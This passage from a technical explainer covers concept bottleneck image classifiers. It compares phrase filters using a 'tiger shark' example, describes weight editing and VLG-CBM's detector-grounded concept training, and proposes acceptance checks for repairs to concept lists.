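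The process repeats until the class has 25 concepts. If ten rounds are not enough, up to five more follow without the CLIP stage, so some lists may contain phrases that CLIP never checked.

Only the first stage protects against lexical shortcuts. The second stage favours phrases that match the class's images, without comparing those phrases with the class name, so it rewards a shared word if CLIP matches images to phrases partly by that word.

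### A short list for "tiger shark"

The table applies a string filter and Label-Free CBM's cut-off of 0.85 to six phrases. The string filter removes any phrase that contains "tiger" or "shark". The similarity scores are invented.

| Phrase | Should it stay? | String filter | Similarity to "tiger shark" | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a large shark" | No, it restates the class | Drops | 0.91 | Drops |
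| "Galeocerdo cuvier" | No, it is the scientific name | Keeps | 0.88 | Drops |
| "a shark fin" | Yes, a fin is a visible part | Drops | 0.86 | Drops |
| "a shark cage" | No, a shark alone can match it | Drops | 0.80 | Keeps |
| "a tiger's whiskers" | No, the shark has none | Drops | 0.80 | Keeps |
| "dark stripes" | Yes | Keeps | 0.62 | Keeps |

The string filter wrongly keeps the scientific name and drops the fin. The similarity filter removes the scientific name, but it also drops the fin and keeps the cage and the whiskers. No other cut-off would solve this, because the fin is closer to the class name than the cage is, so any cut-off low enough to remove the cage also removes the fin.

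The attribute list in Language-Anchored Decomposition would keep "shark fin" if "fin" is among its words for parts, and the method would still drop "shark cage". But it would also keep "tiger whiskers" if "whiskers" is on the list. LaBo's rule would probably keep all three phrases, since none contains both words of the name.

It is better for a filter to mark phrases for rewriting than to delete them automatically. "A shark fin" can become "a triangular fin on the back", and "a shark cage" can become "an underwater cage". The new phrases still describe something visible but don't repeat the class name. The four-cell test can then show whether their scores respond to the fin and the cage.

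### Correcting a single weight

A fin could be clearly visible and still count too much for "tiger shark" against "hammerhead". If the model has a separate weight for each concept and class, a person can edit it. Oikarinen and colleagues start from an image that the model gets wrong although its strongest concepts are right. They choose a concept that matters for the correct class and not for the wrong one, raise its weight for the correct class by $\Delta w$, and lower it for the wrong class by the same amount. If the wrong class leads by $\Delta a$ and the concept's score is $f$, the change that puts the correct class ahead by a margin $b$ is

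$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2f} .$$

With an invented lead of 1.0, a margin of 0.2 and a concept score of 3, $\Delta w$ is 0.2.

In one of their images, the model labelled a hamper as a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for the hamper class. Five such edits, which changed ten of the model's 4.5 million weights, corrected 38 predictions on ImageNet's validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on the ten classes involved and by 0.04 points overall. They report only edits that helped, so the gain on new images might be smaller.

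Editing a weight is the wrong repair when the concept score is wrong. In one case, the model labelled a strainer as a poke bonnet because it gave the image a high score for "a hat". Setting that score to zero by hand corrected the prediction, but the model could make the same mistake on another image of a strainer.

### Learning concept scores from image regions

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, address wrong concept scores by training the model on concepts that an object detector has located in the pictures:

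1. Ask a language model for visual features of each class, as Label-Free CBM does.
2. Give each training image and the phrases for its class to Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text names and draws a box around it.
3. Discard boxes with a confidence below 0.15, and discard any phrase that has no box left in the whole dataset.
4. Train a concept layer to predict which phrases have a box in each image. Some of the training pictures show only the inside of one box, with its phrase as the only correct answer.
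5. Train a second layer to predict the class from a few of these concept scores.

Neither layer uses the similarity between an image and a phrase as its score, so a word such as "shark" can't raise the score as it does with CLIP. The word can still affect the result through the detector, which also takes text. Given the prompt "a shark cage", Grounding DINO might draw a box around a shark. Counting its boxes on photographs of sharks without cages would show how often this happens.

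On CUB, the detector found 97% of the labelled features that were present, but only 72% of its detections were correct. Srivastava and colleagues think the false detections have minimal effect, mainly because the finished model is accurate and its examples look right.

The second step may cause more trouble. The detector searches each image only for the phrases on its own class's list. If "dark stripes" is on the tiger shark's list but not the zebra's, every zebra gets the label "no dark stripes". The concept layer could then learn to recognise tiger sharks and report the result as "dark stripes". Training on the cropped boxes should reduce this, since a crop hides much of the animal. Searching every image for every phrase would remove the false "no" labels, but it would take more computing and produce more false detections.

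The paper also introduces a measure of how many concepts a prediction uses. For $C$ classes, $k$ concepts and final weights $W_{ij}$, the Number of Effective Concepts is

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\} ,$$

the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. If three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5. The aim is to stop a model from recovering the class from a long list of meaningless scores, as a model can with random words. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error from using $k$ random concepts in place of an embedding of length $d$ has an upper limit proportional to $1 - k/d$, so the limit shrinks steadily as the list grows.

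They compared the models at an NEC of 5. The first two columns use CLIP's image encoder, and the last two use ordinary image networks, which LaBo doesn't support.

| Concepts | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, ordinary | CUB, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0% | 25.4% | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| Label-Free CBM | 52.9% | 31.4% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 24.3% | 42.0% | | |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 75.8% |

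VLG-CBM is the most accurate in every column. But random concepts reached 68.9% on CUB with the ordinary network, 15 points more than Label-Free CBM. That network had learned to tell the 200 bird species apart, so even five random combinations of its outputs carry a lot of information about the species. A low NEC therefore makes an explanation short but doesn't guarantee that its phrases mean anything.

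A short explanation has the advantage of showing the reader nearly everything the prediction depends on. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, compared with 49% for Label-Free CBM and 81% for LaBo. VLG-CBM had trained with about five weights per class, so the cut removed few of them.

Training on regions didn't reduce the influence of backgrounds. On Waterbirds, which places birds from CUB in front of other scenes, VLG-CBM and the ordinary network both scored 69.83%. VLG-CBM uses that same network to process the image, and its concept layer's only input is that network's output.

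### Acceptance checks

A repair should pass three tests, on images that nobody used to find the fault or choose the new wording.

**Images of the unwanted sense.** A new name for the bird class "crane" can be tested by counting how many photographs of construction cranes the classifier labels as the bird under the old name and under the new one. If the construction crane is also a class, its accuracy should rise. For a compound such as "sea lion", the photographs should show lions.

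To test a rewritten concept, researchers can repeat the comparison of photographs with and without the named part. "An underwater cage" should also score high on a photograph of an empty cage. If it doesn't, the phrase may still depend on the shark.

Testing a repair involves checking overall accuracy and then accuracy on the classes most similar to the one that changed. A new name can correct the predictions for 20 crane photographs and cause 20 heron photographs to be misclassified, which leaves the total the same. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so a class accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 6 points. Counting the individual predictions that changed is more informative than comparing accuracy before and after.

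Unchanged accuracy shows that the repair did no overall harm to the predictions, but not that the explanation improved. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest total, and very different concepts can lead to the same prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with no filters, and the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With all the filters, the largest weights were for four wheels and a steering wheel. Accuracy was 86.6% without the filters and 86.3% with them. On ImageNet, switching off only the class-name filter added 291 concepts and changed accuracy from 71.89% to 71.93%.

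Classification accuracy can also be high when most of the concepts are wrong. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a model using CLIP's concept scores on CUB reached 75.8% accuracy on the species but only 24.4% on the concepts. On an easier dataset with 18 concepts, the figures were 95.6% and 58.9%.

Language-Anchored Decomposition rebuilds a classifier's internal activations from maps of where CLIP finds each phrase in the image. When Akash and colleagues replaced those maps with freely learned, unnamed ones, the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt activations still agreed fully with the originals. But a score for how much removing the top concepts harmed the predictions fell from 0.902 to 0.507. This deletion test revealed a change that the agreement between predictions did not show. Like the removal test on EZPC, though, it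 can't show whether a phrase matches what the model responds to. Only the images without the feature can be used to check that.

A successful repair may lower accuracy, because a misleading score for "a shark cage" can still help separate sharks from other animals. Oikarinen and colleagues expected their filters to lower accuracy slightly for a similar reason, since filtering leaves the model fewer concepts to use. Anyone repairing a list should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. Otherwise, they may keep the old wording just because it scored half a point higher.
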